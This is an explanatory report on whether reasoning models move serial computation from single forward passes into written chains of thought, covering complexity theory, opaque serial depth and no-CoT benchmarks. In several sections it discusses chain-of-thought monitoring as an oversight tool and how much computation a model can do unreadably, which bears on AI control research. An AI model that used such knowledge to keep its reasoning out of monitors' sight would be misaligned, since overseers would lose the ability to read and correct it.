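# Whether Reasoning Models Have Moved Computation from Single Forward Passes into Written Reasoning

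## What would it mean for computation to move into written reasoning?

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time. Since 2024, developers have trained many of them to write at length before they answer. In this text, called the chain of thought (CoT), the model plans, works through intermediate results, and often revisits mistakes. A model trained to produce a long CoT is called a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples, and much of the recent progress on hard mathematics and programming problems has come with this kind of training.

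A reasoning model's answer might come mainly from computation inside the network, or it might depend on results the model wrote down along the way. The difference matters for overseeing AI systems. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* to catch misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, which works best if the important reasoning has to pass through the text. The difference also matters for interpretability research, where most methods explain a single forward pass. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) consider this too fine-grained, in *Thought Anchors*, for models that take their own output as input.

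A small puzzle helps to make the question exact. The table below sends each digit to another digit.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to | 7 | 4 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

Starting at 3 and applying the table six times gives 8, 6, 1, 4, 0, 7, so the answer is 7. Each lookup needs the result of the one before. A computation's serial depth is the length of its longest chain of operations that depend on each other like this. The table is arbitrary, so no model can have memorized the answer.

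### One forward pass

A model receives the table and the question as a sequence of tokens, the units of text in its vocabulary, such as common words, fragments of words, digits and punctuation. The network first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. *Iteration Head* (Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues, 2024) summarises the two steps in each layer. Attention combines information from different positions in the sequence, and a small feedforward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds its results to the vector that came in and passes the sum to the next layer. These intermediate vectors are the network's activations.

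Each layer has several attention heads. A head computes a query at the current position and compares it with keys computed at that position and all earlier ones, but not later ones. It then copies in information from the positions where the match is strongest.

At the top, the network converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One run from bottom to top is called a forward pass. Software outside the network then picks a token according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It appends the token to the sequence and starts the next pass.

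If the model must answer the puzzle without writing anything first (a no-CoT answer), it has to get from 3 to 7 in a single forward pass. In the straightforward method, an early layer labels each right-hand digit in the table with its left-hand partner, so the 8 in the fourth entry is marked "partner of 3". In a higher layer, a head at the last position looks up the partner of 3 and retrieves 8. The network can't form the query for the partner of 8 until it has that result, so it retrieves 6 in a later layer. It then retrieves 1, 4, 0 and 7 in the same way, each in a higher layer than the one before. This method uses seven layers, one for labelling and six for lookups. It also needs six separate copies of the lookup machinery, because the layers of a standard transformer (the architecture behind nearly all these models) do not share weights.

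Seven is not a strict minimum. This table happens to form a single cycle through all ten digits, so six steps forward lead to the same digit as four steps back (9, 2, 5, 7). Given enough positions to work on, a network could also build a two-step table, use it to build a four-step table, and go from 3 to 6 to 7 in two jumps. The number of steps in a puzzle is therefore only a rough guide to the depth it needs, and the formal theory of what one pass can compute has to account for such shortcuts.

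Trained networks seem to chain lookups through their layers. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented facts ("Jennifer's instructor is Robert") and on questions that chained two, three or four of them. With enough data, the models answered in a single pass, and the intermediate names appeared in order from shallower layers to deeper ones. The number of layers required grew in proportion to the number of steps, but the amount of training data required grew much faster. On the larger dataset, four-step questions required a hundred times as many training examples as two-step questions.

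Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, studied almost exactly the table puzzle, with 16 items on a cycle. An ordinary 32-layer network learned it in four of five training runs at a suitable learning rate. On four-step questions, only the starting item was readable in the first 25 layers, and all three intermediate items and the answer appeared between layers 26 and 30. On a cycle of 32 items, where walking backwards no longer saves any steps, the same design never got past the first lookup in three runs. These networks are tiny by current standards, but they had more layers than the puzzle needed, and training still did not result in them using the extra layers.

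### What a written token changes

If the model can write down intermediate results, the first pass needs only one lookup, and the network's output gives most of the probability to 8. Sampling picks 8 and appends it to the sequence. The next pass takes that 8 as input at the bottom of the network, so all the layers can process it. The second pass produces 6, the third produces 1, and the sixth produces 7. Each pass does only one lookup, apart from keeping count.

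The software stores the keys and values that attention computes at each position and layer in a KV cache, and later positions read them instead of recomputing them. Hidden results can therefore move from one forward pass to a later one without becoming text, but only into higher layers. If the network has reached 1 by layer 20 at some position in the question, a later position can read that 1 in layer 21 and continue to 4 and 0 in the layers above. It cannot take the 1 back to the first layer, because only a sampled token carries a result from the top of the network to the bottom.

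The tokens also determine everything in the cache. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as one function applied repeatedly to a growing sequence. If the software discarded the cache and processed the same text again, it would compute the same values.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps in a transformer must pass through the chain of thought. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this into a measure called opaque serial depth, which is roughly the longest run of dependent operations that a system can perform without passing through something readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related measure, by which a model that reasons in ordinary text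 has no more opaque serial depth over an entire chain of thought than in a single forward pass at full length.

All of this depends on the architecture. Looped transformers run the same layers several times before they emit a token, and some share cached activations between rounds. MBaert (2026) points out in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument* that in such a model, a hidden result from a later layer might reach earlier layers without being written.

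In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied questions that chain two facts, where lower layers find the first fact and upper layers use it to find the second. They suspected that models sometimes fail because they find the first fact too late, in layers that no longer hold the second. When they copied the activation from a later layer into an earlier layer of a second pass, the model often produced the right answer. Writing a token routinely does something similar, because the output of the last layer becomes input to the first layer of the next pass.

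However, the method looks unreliable for locating the second lookup. *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) repeated it and found that some pair of layers beat the control in every run, but it was not always the same pair. One pair beat the control by almost nine points in one run and fell a point behind it in the next, which used fresh questions.

Writing an intermediate result as text can lose information, because an activation holds thousands of numbers, while a sampled token is one choice from a fixed vocabulary. If the model gives 8 a probability of 0.7 and 5 a probability of 0.3, it will sometimes write 5 when it samples. The next five lookups then start from 5 instead of 8, so even if they are all correct, they give 2, 9, 3, 8 and 6, and the model answers 6.

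The text only stores the results of computation done in forward passes, which produce every written token, including those in the chain of thought. Levy and colleagues compare the model to someone whose memory resets every ten seconds while solving a problem at a whiteboard, and who can add one word to the board before each reset. The person thinks during those ten seconds and relies on the board to continue after each reset, but much of the thinking may never be written down.

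With the table, a model could write all six results. It could write only 6, 4 and 7, doing two lookups per pass, or it could write only the final 7. On the step-by-step method the same six lookups take place in each case, and what varies is how many of them fall inside one pass. When people ask whether computation has moved into written reasoning, they are asking about this division of labour. (The written marks need not mean what they appear to mean, either. A model that wrote 18, 16, 11, 14, 10, 17 and subtracted ten whenever it read them would do just as well.)

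Training does not always produce the intermediate divisions between written and unwritten computation. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to multiply long series of elements from a group of 60, a task they chose because it is hard to shortcut with parallel computation. Models solved it when they wrote the running product after every element, but could only guess the answer when they wrote it less often.

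Writing also changes what machinery a pass needs. Interpretability researchers use the word circuit for a set of attention heads, neurons or other internal features that, as interventions show, carry out a particular computation in a forward pass. A typical intervention is activation patching: the researcher replaces an activation with the one from a run on a different question and measures how far the answer shifts. (Complexity theorists also speak of circuits, meaning networks of logic gates, usually called Boolean circuits.)

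Cabannes and colleagues describe a two-layer model, with one attention head per layer, that learned a circuit for written steps. It processes a list of inputs one by one and writes the updated result after each. The first head finds the marker at the end of the input, the second uses it to fetch the next item, and the final feedforward network combines this item with the last written result. They also trained a model only to copy strings, then retrained just the final feedforward network to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Accuracy reached 100%, so the attention heads apparently served as a general mechanism for working from written results. Their evidence is mostly attention patterns plus this retraining, which is weaker than patching would provide, but it fits the table puzzle well. A model needs lookup machinery at six different depths to answer without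 CoT, but it can reuse one circuit six times if it writes out the steps.

### How training on checked answers produces a reasoning model

Training starts with a base model, which has learned in pretraining to predict the next token across a large body of text. It can already write out steps if a prompt asks for them. In reinforcement learning, developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and the attempts differ because sampling is random. The program rewards the attempts that end in the right answer. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. Over many rounds, ways of writing that tend to end in correct answers become more common. Developers make many smaller reasoning models by distillation instead, training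 them to imitate reasoning text that a stronger model wrote.

On the table puzzle, attempts that jump straight to an answer will mostly be wrong, and attempts that write 8, 6, 1, 4, 0, 7 will mostly be right, so the reward favours writing out the steps. But the reward depends only on the final 7. Korbak and colleagues note that training doesn't supervise the chain of thought directly and shapes it only through its contribution to a well-rewarded answer. Sheffield and colleagues observe that sampling is not differentiable, so the training signal also can't flow back from one pass, through the sampled token, into the previous pass. The procedure doesn't specify how many lookups the model should do in each pass, so the model ends up with whatever division of labour earned reward.

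This training could even improve the single pass without making the answer depend on the written reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) compared models trained on the same tasks with and without a chain of thought. The two versions differed in accuracy by about 5 points on average on tasks where the chain scored low for both causal importance and sufficiency, and by 18 points on the other tasks.

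### Extension, relocation and replacement

Suppose a base model that answers immediately can apply the table twice but not six times. After training, it writes out its steps and solves the six-step puzzle. There are three accounts of what happened to the computation.

Extension is the view that the written steps do new work. The base model never got from 3 to 7 in a single pass, but the reasoning model gets there over a series of passes. Relocation is the view that the written steps do work that a single pass used to do. The base model went from 3 to 6 in one pass, whereas the reasoning model writes 8 first. Replacement is the view that, in addition to relocation, the network has lost its internal two-step mechanism or no longer uses it.

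| | No-CoT accuracy before and after training | Changes inside the network | Effect of deleting the written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Low before on the problems that improve, and still low after | Old circuits intact; changes in what the model writes and how it uses it | Accuracy falls to the base model's no-CoT level |
| Relocation | High before, about as high after | Old circuit intact but less active while the model writes | Little loss, since one pass can redo the work |
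| Replacement | High before, clearly lower after | Old circuit weakened, or intact and idle even when the model must answer at once | Accuracy falls below the base model's no-CoT level |

Some of these predictions need careful testing. Deleting a written step is a poor test for relocation, because the network can go back to doing the computation internally. Altering the step works better. If the written 8 is changed to a 5, a model that relies on its text will continue with 2, while one that has already worked out the second step internally will still write 6. Replacement may or may not be recoverable. If the old circuit is idle, a different prompt or a little retraining might bring it back, but if it is gone, neither should restore it quickly.

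The three accounts can also apply to different parts of the same problem. In the example, relocation or replacement could describe the first two lookups and extension the remaining four. None of the accounts requires training to have created an ability from nothing. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level maths problems that a model got right only after reinforcement learning, and the base model solved each of them at least once in 64 tries. These could still be cases of extension, because a base model can write steps too, and extension depends on whether a single pass could have done the work.

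Much of this evidence depends on no-CoT accuracy, which is an imperfect measure. It can fall because a reasoning model has little practice at answering in that format. It can also overstate how much multi-step reasoning a model does internally. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes models that skip the intermediate step by linking the start of a question directly to its answer. In one study it cites, performance dropped by nearly a factor of three when such shortcuts were unavailable. Arbitrary tables like the one above are useful because they prevent these shortcuts, but they are very different from the problems people give to reasoning models.

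On more realistic problems, He and colleagues erased the chain of thought of four open reasoning models and forced an immediate answer. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. A drop this large is evidence against relocation as the main explanation for those problems, because a model that could still solve them without written reasoning could have done so. Distinguishing extension from replacement also requires measuring how many of the same problems the base models could solve without written reasoning before they were trained to reason.

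## Why can a single forward pass not do long serial computations?

A 60-layer network runs its input through 60 layers in each forward pass, whether the question requires six lookups or six thousand, because the architecture fixes the depth of a pass. Complexity theorists, who classify problems by the resources needed to solve them, have proved theorems about what transformers can compute with and without written steps. These theorems explain well why writing out steps helps, but they are a poor guide to when a particular model starts to need them.

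### Constant-depth threshold circuits

Theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits, networks of logic gates that work on 0s and 1s. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation would take with unlimited parallel hardware.

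A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem at every size takes a family of circuits, one for each input length n. The class TC0 contains the problems that such a family can solve with these four kinds of gate, if the depth is the same for every n and the size grows no faster than a polynomial such as n² or n³. A gate may have any number of inputs. Without majority gates the class shrinks to AC0, whose circuits can't determine whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. TC0 circuits can do this, and they can also add up a long list of numbers, multiply and divide. But because their depth is fixed, they can't take more sequential steps when the input gets longer.

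*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines the usual proof that a single forward pass falls within TC0. A small circuit of constant depth can compute each operation in a layer, such as scoring the matches between queries and keys or applying the feedforward network. Averaging what attention retrieves is the operation that needs majority gates, because it adds up numbers from all n positions. Stacking these circuits gives one whose depth is the number of layers times a constant. Since the number of layers doesn't change with n, the depth doesn't either.

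The proof assumes that the network stores each number with roughly log n bits, just enough to tell n positions apart. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that networks with constant precision have a tighter limit and cannot get beyond AC0. Roughly speaking, this is because rounding eventually makes counting fail. For example, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 has no value between 256 and 258, so a count that goes up by one at a time gets stuck at 256.

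### One gate per written step

Li and colleagues prove in their main theorem that if circuits of size T can solve a problem, a transformer with a constant number of layers can solve it by writing T tokens before it answers. This holds regardless of the circuits' depth.

The proof constructs the network by hand. It numbers the gates so that each one comes after the gates that feed it. The vector that marks each position also stores the type of the next gate and the numbers of the two gates that feed it. In each forward pass, attention uses those numbers to fetch the two input values from the question or from earlier written tokens. The feedforward network then applies the gate, and the model writes the resulting 0 or 1.

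For example, a model can evaluate the circuit "y and not x", with x = 0 and y = 1, in two passes. The first pass reads x, applies NOT and writes 1. The second reads y and the written 1, applies AND and writes 1. A circuit with a million gates in sequence would take a million passes, but no pass would have to be deeper than these two. In the proof's terms, writing down an intermediate result resets its depth to zero, as writing 8 does in the table puzzle.

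Very short chains add almost no computational power in this theory. Suppose the model writes ten tokens, each of them 0 or 1. There are only 1,024 possible chains, so a shallow circuit can process all of them in parallel and keep the one the model would have written. For T tokens, this takes 2^T copies of the computation. The number of copies stays polynomial if T grows like log n, so the whole computation still fits into constant depth. If T grows like n, the number becomes exponential and this method no longer works.

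Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) reached similar results by a different method in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. They showed that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a step-by-step computer, by writing t tokens. They also proved upper limits on what a transformer can compute with t tokens.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
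|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most the problems in L, the class solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory |
| About n | All regular languages, and nothing beyond the context-sensitive languages |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P, the class solvable in polynomial time |

A regular language is a problem that a machine can solve by reading the input once, using a fixed number of states. One example is working out where a ball ends up after a long series of shuffles among five cups. Context-sensitive languages are a much broader class, so the third row leaves a wide gap between what linear chains can certainly do and what they might do. The last row is exact, although Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably impractical.

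Their construction uses the same network for all input lengths, which makes it more realistic than the one by Li and colleagues, where the network may change with the length and stores the target circuit in its position vectors. Their construction still needs some nonstandard features, including attention that splits its weight equally among the best matches. The upper limits in the table hold without those features.

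### Tests on small transformers

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers of various depths on four tasks. One was modular addition, in which the model adds a list of numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by, for example, 7. TC0 circuits can do this. The other three tasks appear to be serial: composing a list of permutations of five items (the cups), repeatedly squaring a number modulo a prime, and computing the output of a Boolean circuit described in the prompt.

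The comparison used three versions of the model. The first was trained only on final answers. The second was trained to write out the intermediate results and read them back. The third was trained to predict the same intermediate results at positions inside the question, but could not read its predictions back. The third version is a control that gets the extra supervision without the extra serial steps.

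Models without written steps mostly stayed at about 20% accuracy on the permutations, which is what guessing among five items would give. Written steps brought large gains on all three serial tasks, especially for shallow models, and with them a single layer was enough for repeated squaring. On modular addition, shallow models handled moderately long inputs with the extra teaching, and writing still helped on longer ones. But the researchers designed the written chains and, in the written-steps condition, measured how well the model continued a correct chain. These results therefore don't show whether a model would find such chains without help.

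Writing more tokens also gives a model more computation of every kind, so gains like these need not come from serial depth. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of serial depth from that of extra computation by comparing one long chain with many short ones. Its task lists a graph's links in random order and asks which of two points connects to a starting point. Following the links is much like following the table.

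They proved that one chain of polynomial length can solve this problem. If TC0 doesn't contain all of L, a majority vote among polynomially many chains of constant length does essentially no better than a coin flip. This is because a TC0 circuit can run all the short chains in parallel and count the votes, so voting adds no power beyond that of a single pass.

In the experiments, a small transformer trained on the task and a 32-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 behaved as this predicts. Over part of the range, offsetting a small cut in the length of the chains required a large increase in their number. Mirtaheri and colleagues also trained transformers on the task with reinforcement learning and saw the chains gradually lengthen. So rewarding correct answers can be enough to make a model write more serial steps on a problem that needs them.

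### Limits of the argument

The TC0 result applies to inputs that grow without bound. It means a given network must fail on some problems once the inputs are long enough. However, it doesn't rule out six or even sixty lookups in a single forward pass, because a shallow circuit can answer any finite set of questions by storing all the answers.

Chen, Peng and Wu proved in 2024 that a transformer with L layers cannot compose L functions in sequence once the prompt is long enough relative to its width. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated the required length for existing models. For Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, it is 57,344 raised to the power 2^112. That number has more than 10^34 digits, so no prompt will ever be long enough for the limit to apply.

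Chen, Peng and Wu's separation needs no unproved assumptions, but most of the others depend on them. TC0 lies inside L, and L lies inside P. As of August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta list it as open whether TC0 and P are the same class. If they were, written steps would add nothing to what log-precision transformers can do in principle, though hardly anyone expects this. In the constant-precision case, the gap is proven without such assumptions, because AC0 is known to be smaller than P.

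A major 2026 advance on the algebraic version of P versus NP does not separate TC0 from L or P. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post from November, explains a computer-checked proof by Anthropic that the permanent of a matrix (the determinant without its minus signs) has no algebraic circuits of polynomial size. The gates of an algebraic circuit add and multiply whole numbers or other quantities instead of combining bits.

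Parallel shortcuts matter more in practice. A network can keep doubling the number of steps the digit table covers, as in the two-step and four-step tables mentioned earlier, and update the digit whenever a table of the right size is ready. Applying the original table k times then takes about log₂ k rounds, so 1,000 applications take about ten rounds and a million take about twenty.

This requires width, because each round needs a lookup for every entry in the table. The work also has to happen at positions after the table, since a position can't attend to later ones. But if each round took one layer, a 60-layer network would have enough depth for more applications than anyone could write out. The number of rounds still grows with k, so the shortcut doesn't by itself bring the problem into TC0, though the distinction hardly matters for a network of that size.

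How much a shortcut saves depends on the problem. Modular addition can be done in constant depth. Composing permutations of five items probably can't, but a network can multiply neighbouring pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, finishing a list of 1,000 in ten rounds. For repeated squaring, cryptographers conjecture that under certain conditions no parallel method is substantially faster than squaring n times in a row, and they have built time-lock puzzles on this conjecture. The version that Li and colleagues trained on does not quite meet those conditions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example closer to everyday reasoning, which is planning a series of actions with uncertain outcomes. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits of logarithmic depth cannot solve the general form of this problem.

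Training may also fail to find a computation that the network could express. The 32-layer networks of Sesodia and colleagues were deep enough for the doubling method, yet on a cycle of 32 items they never got past the first lookup. The theory of a single pass describes what the best possible weights can do, and trained weights can do much worse. The theorems about written steps have the same limitation, since their proofs choose the weights by hand. They show that extension is possible, meaning that written steps can do work no single pass could do, but not that a given reasoning model does this.

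### The depth of real models in numbers

Opaque serial depth measures serial computation with a specific number instead of just calling it "constant". Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the whole computation, including every forward pass and every token passed between them, as one large circuit whose gates do elementary arithmetic on one or two numbers. They mark some points in the circuit as interpretable, typically the input tokens and every token the model writes. For each marked point, they take the function that computes it from earlier marked points and find the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size for that function. The opaque serial depth is the largest of these depths.

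Finding the shallowest possible circuit is usually intractable, so in practice the method gives upper bounds on depth. Most of the depth comes from sums. A gate can add only two numbers, so adding n numbers takes log₂ n levels, using the same pairing trick as with the permutations. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion version. Context length contributes little, accounting for only 340 levels in the largest model at the maximum length.

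Sheffield and colleagues, at Redwood Research, allow each gate to be any function of two 32-bit values. For a standard transformer, they arrive at approximately

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the hidden size (the length of the vector at each position) and S is the sequence length, with the logarithms rounded up. Each layer contains four sums whose length scales with the hidden size, and attention adds one over the sequence. The 17 covers the remaining operations, including a sum inside each attention head.

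For a model with 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, log₂ d is 13 and log₂ S is 17. Each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86, so all 60 layers contribute 5,160. Doubling the hidden size would add only 240, while doubling the number of layers would add another 5,160.

If the model writes 10,000 tokens, the longest chain of dependent operations can reach roughly 10,000 × 5,160, or 51.6 million. The opaque serial depth is unchanged, because the chain between one token and the next is still at most 5,160 operations long. Each operation is an addition or something similar, and one step of reasoning can take many of them. In the table puzzle, the straightforward method uses a whole layer for each lookup, so this model could do about 59 lookups in one pass and at least 10,000 if it writes 10,000 tokens.

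Figures from the two definitions can't be compared directly. Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954 for the smallest Gemma 3 model, less than half the earlier bound, because their gates can do more at once and they optimise the circuit further. Trends within one definition are more informative. In open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active on each token, so doubling the depth takes about 16 times as many active parameters. Sheffield and colleagues project that depth will grow about 22% per year if training compute keeps growing fivefold per year.

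No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Two recent ones are unusually deep for their number of layers. Most of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth comes from a repeated normalization of 16 numbers at a time, with no learned parameters, and Sheffield and colleagues attribute its high depth to a flaw in their definition. They take Kimi-K3 more seriously, because its extra depth comes from a different attention mechanism that could do real computation. Companies do not publish the depth of their closed models, although OpenAI's chief scientist has said that its frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4.

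Developers have instead added serial computation by having models write more. Going from 100 written tokens to 10,000 multiplies the available serial depth by 100. At 1.22 times per year, the depth of a forward pass would take about 23 years to grow by the same factor. Deeper passes are therefore unlikely to explain much of the recent progress on problems with many dependent steps, though models may have learned to use their existing depth better.

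### Which benchmarks gain from written steps?

Kurtulush also tested whether these ideas predict results on ordinary benchmarks, using three models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length: Qwen-2.5 7B, Qwen-2.5 32B and Llama-3.1 8B. Each model answered the same questions twice, once with room for a chain of thought and once with its output limited, usually to 32 tokens.

Written steps raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and by 55 to 68 points on the harder MATH set. They added only 0 to 4.6 points on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and ARC-Challenge (school science). Kurtulush had wrongly predicted that they would lower accuracy on MMLU.

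The results within GSM8K are more informative because they compare problems of the same general kind. The larger Qwen model's accuracy varied with the number of arithmetic steps as follows.

| Arithmetic steps in the problem | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without written steps | 54.2% | 53.8% | 18.0% | 7.1% |
| Accuracy with written steps | 97.9% | 94.8% | 91.5% | 92.9% |

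The last column covers only 14 problems, but the one before it covers 294. Memorised answers don't explain the pattern well either, because written steps still added 60 to 65 points when Kurtulush switched to a version of GSM8K with changed names and numbers.

Other parts of the study are weaker. MMLU and ARC questions are widely available online, so the models may have seen many of the answers in training, in which case written steps would help little. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, writing out reasoning first raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 23 points and lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's by 29. Kurtulush has no explanation for the drop. The "no written steps" condition there also allowed up to 256 tokens of code, which can take up to 256 forward passes rather than one. Finally, the study's design can't separate the effect of serial depth from that of the amount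 of additional computation.

Kurtulush groups GSM8K with the P-complete problems, the hardest in P to parallelise. This is misleading because P-completeness describes how difficulty grows as inputs get larger, and GSM8K problems take only two to eight steps. Nothing in the theory prevents a 64-layer network from doing five arithmetic steps in one pass, yet the larger Qwen model, which has 64 layers, mostly fails at four to six. The practical limit on these problems therefore seems to come from what training taught the network to do in one pass, rather than from its number of layers.

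## How much can models work out without writing anything?

Newer models get further in one pass than those Kurtulush tested, in some cases much further. We might expect this if training sets the practical limit of a single pass.

An older meta-analysis, *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), gathered results from more than 100 papers. Sprague, Yin and colleagues also ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. They found that writing out steps helped mainly on mathematics and formal logic. On MMLU, doing so made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Kurtulush found much the same pattern.

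In 2024, models mostly wrote out steps when prompted to, but reinforcement learning has since made long reasoning the default. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports large gains from reasoning in frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on science questions and code generation as well as competition mathematics. Harder test questions may explain part of the difference from 2024.

However, the gain from writing is the difference between a model's scores with and without CoT, so it can grow even while the no-CoT score rises. Measuring changes in single-pass ability requires tracking the no-CoT score itself.

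### The no-CoT time horizon

A score of 45% means little without knowing how hard the problems are. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled human. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. To find it, researchers record which tasks the model solves and fit a logistic curve, which can be written as

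P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half. With h = 3.5 minutes and b = 1, the curve gives 67% for a task of 1.75 minutes, 33% for one of 7 minutes and 20% for one of 14 minutes. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks and has nothing to do with how long the model runs.

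In a December 2025 post, *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research applied this method to answers given without written reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes on competition mathematics, and models' horizons had been doubling about every nine months.

A companion post, Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), describes the 907 problems. About two thirds come from a US middle-school competition, and most of the rest come from Hungarian high-school contests. Opus 4.5 solves about half of the problems in the three-to-four-minute range. It correctly counted the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (105), but not the three-digit palindromes divisible by 11 (there are 8).

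Greenblatt assembled this set because the usual sets no longer measure computation. On older competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 80% to 90% without writing anything, and it did as well on hard problems as on easy ones. A model that worked out its answers would do worse on harder problems, so Opus 4.5 had probably memorised many of the answers. On the new set, the success rate falls smoothly as problems get harder. Some of these problems are probably in the training data too, but with their answers alongside them less often.

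The human times are the weakest part of the measurement because they were estimated by a model rather than measured. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5, with reasoning switched on, how long each problem would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, a selective US high-school contest. If every estimate were twice the true time, the horizon would be doubled too, but the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that vary with difficulty would distort the doubling time as well. The nine-month doubling time is therefore more reliable than the 3.5-minute horizon, though neither is precise.

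Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the same problems when it answered immediately and 90.6% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

### Filler tokens and repeated problems

Greenblatt also tested whether models do better with more text to process before they answer, even if the text is no help in itself. One version of the prompt added filler tokens (the numbers from 1 to 300) after the problem. Another stated the problem five times. The model still had to answer immediately. The table gives the percentage of the 907 problems that each selected model solved.

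| Model | Problem stated once | Problem stated five times | Filler counting to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9 | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.5 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 19.1 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9 | 20.3 | 20.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 31.0 | 29.1 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 19.2 | 21.9 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 42.3 | 44.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 51.0 |

Opus 4.5's score rises from 45% to 51% with either filler or repeats, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gain nothing. Earlier researchers got a benefit from filler only after special training on a narrow task. Opus 3, from early 2024, is the first model with a measurable gain, but the much newer GPT-5.1 has none. Greenblatt estimates that repeats multiply the time horizon by roughly 1.3 for models that can use them.

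The wording of the prompt doesn't explain the gain. When Greenblatt told Opus 4.5 that filler would follow but left it out, the score was 45.8%, almost the same as with no filler. When he included the filler but not the explanation, the score was 50.4%. Rows of dots and lorem ipsum text worked about as well as counting.

A second test set of generated arithmetic helps to show what the extra tokens can do. One of its expressions is

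(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)),

where // means dividing and rounding down. The right-hand part goes from −805 to −27, then 1,836, then −1,901, and each of these results needs the one before. Only 77 − −56 = 133 is independent and can be done at the same time. The last subtraction gives 2,034, so there are six operations, and five of them form a chain.

Each filler token gets its own vector at every layer, which the network can use as working space. One position could compute 133 while another works on −805. But hidden results reach later positions only at higher layers, so a chain of dependent operations has to fit within a single pass through the layers, no matter how many filler tokens there are. If the model wrote down −805, later positions could continue the chain from the first layer. The filler token "150" would be the same whatever the network had computed, so it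 can't carry a result back to the first layer. In the terms of Sheffield and colleagues, filler leaves the opaque serial depth practically unchanged.

Filler can still help on problems that look very serial, as Greenblatt points out. Multiplying 27 by 68 is one step for a person, but a network can work out 27 × 60 and 27 × 8 at different positions and add them. With more positions, it may finish each operation in fewer layers, leaving more layers for the rest of the chain. Repeating the problem has a further advantage because a model can't attend to later text. It processes the first words of a problem before it reaches the question, but every word of the second copy can draw on the whole of the first.

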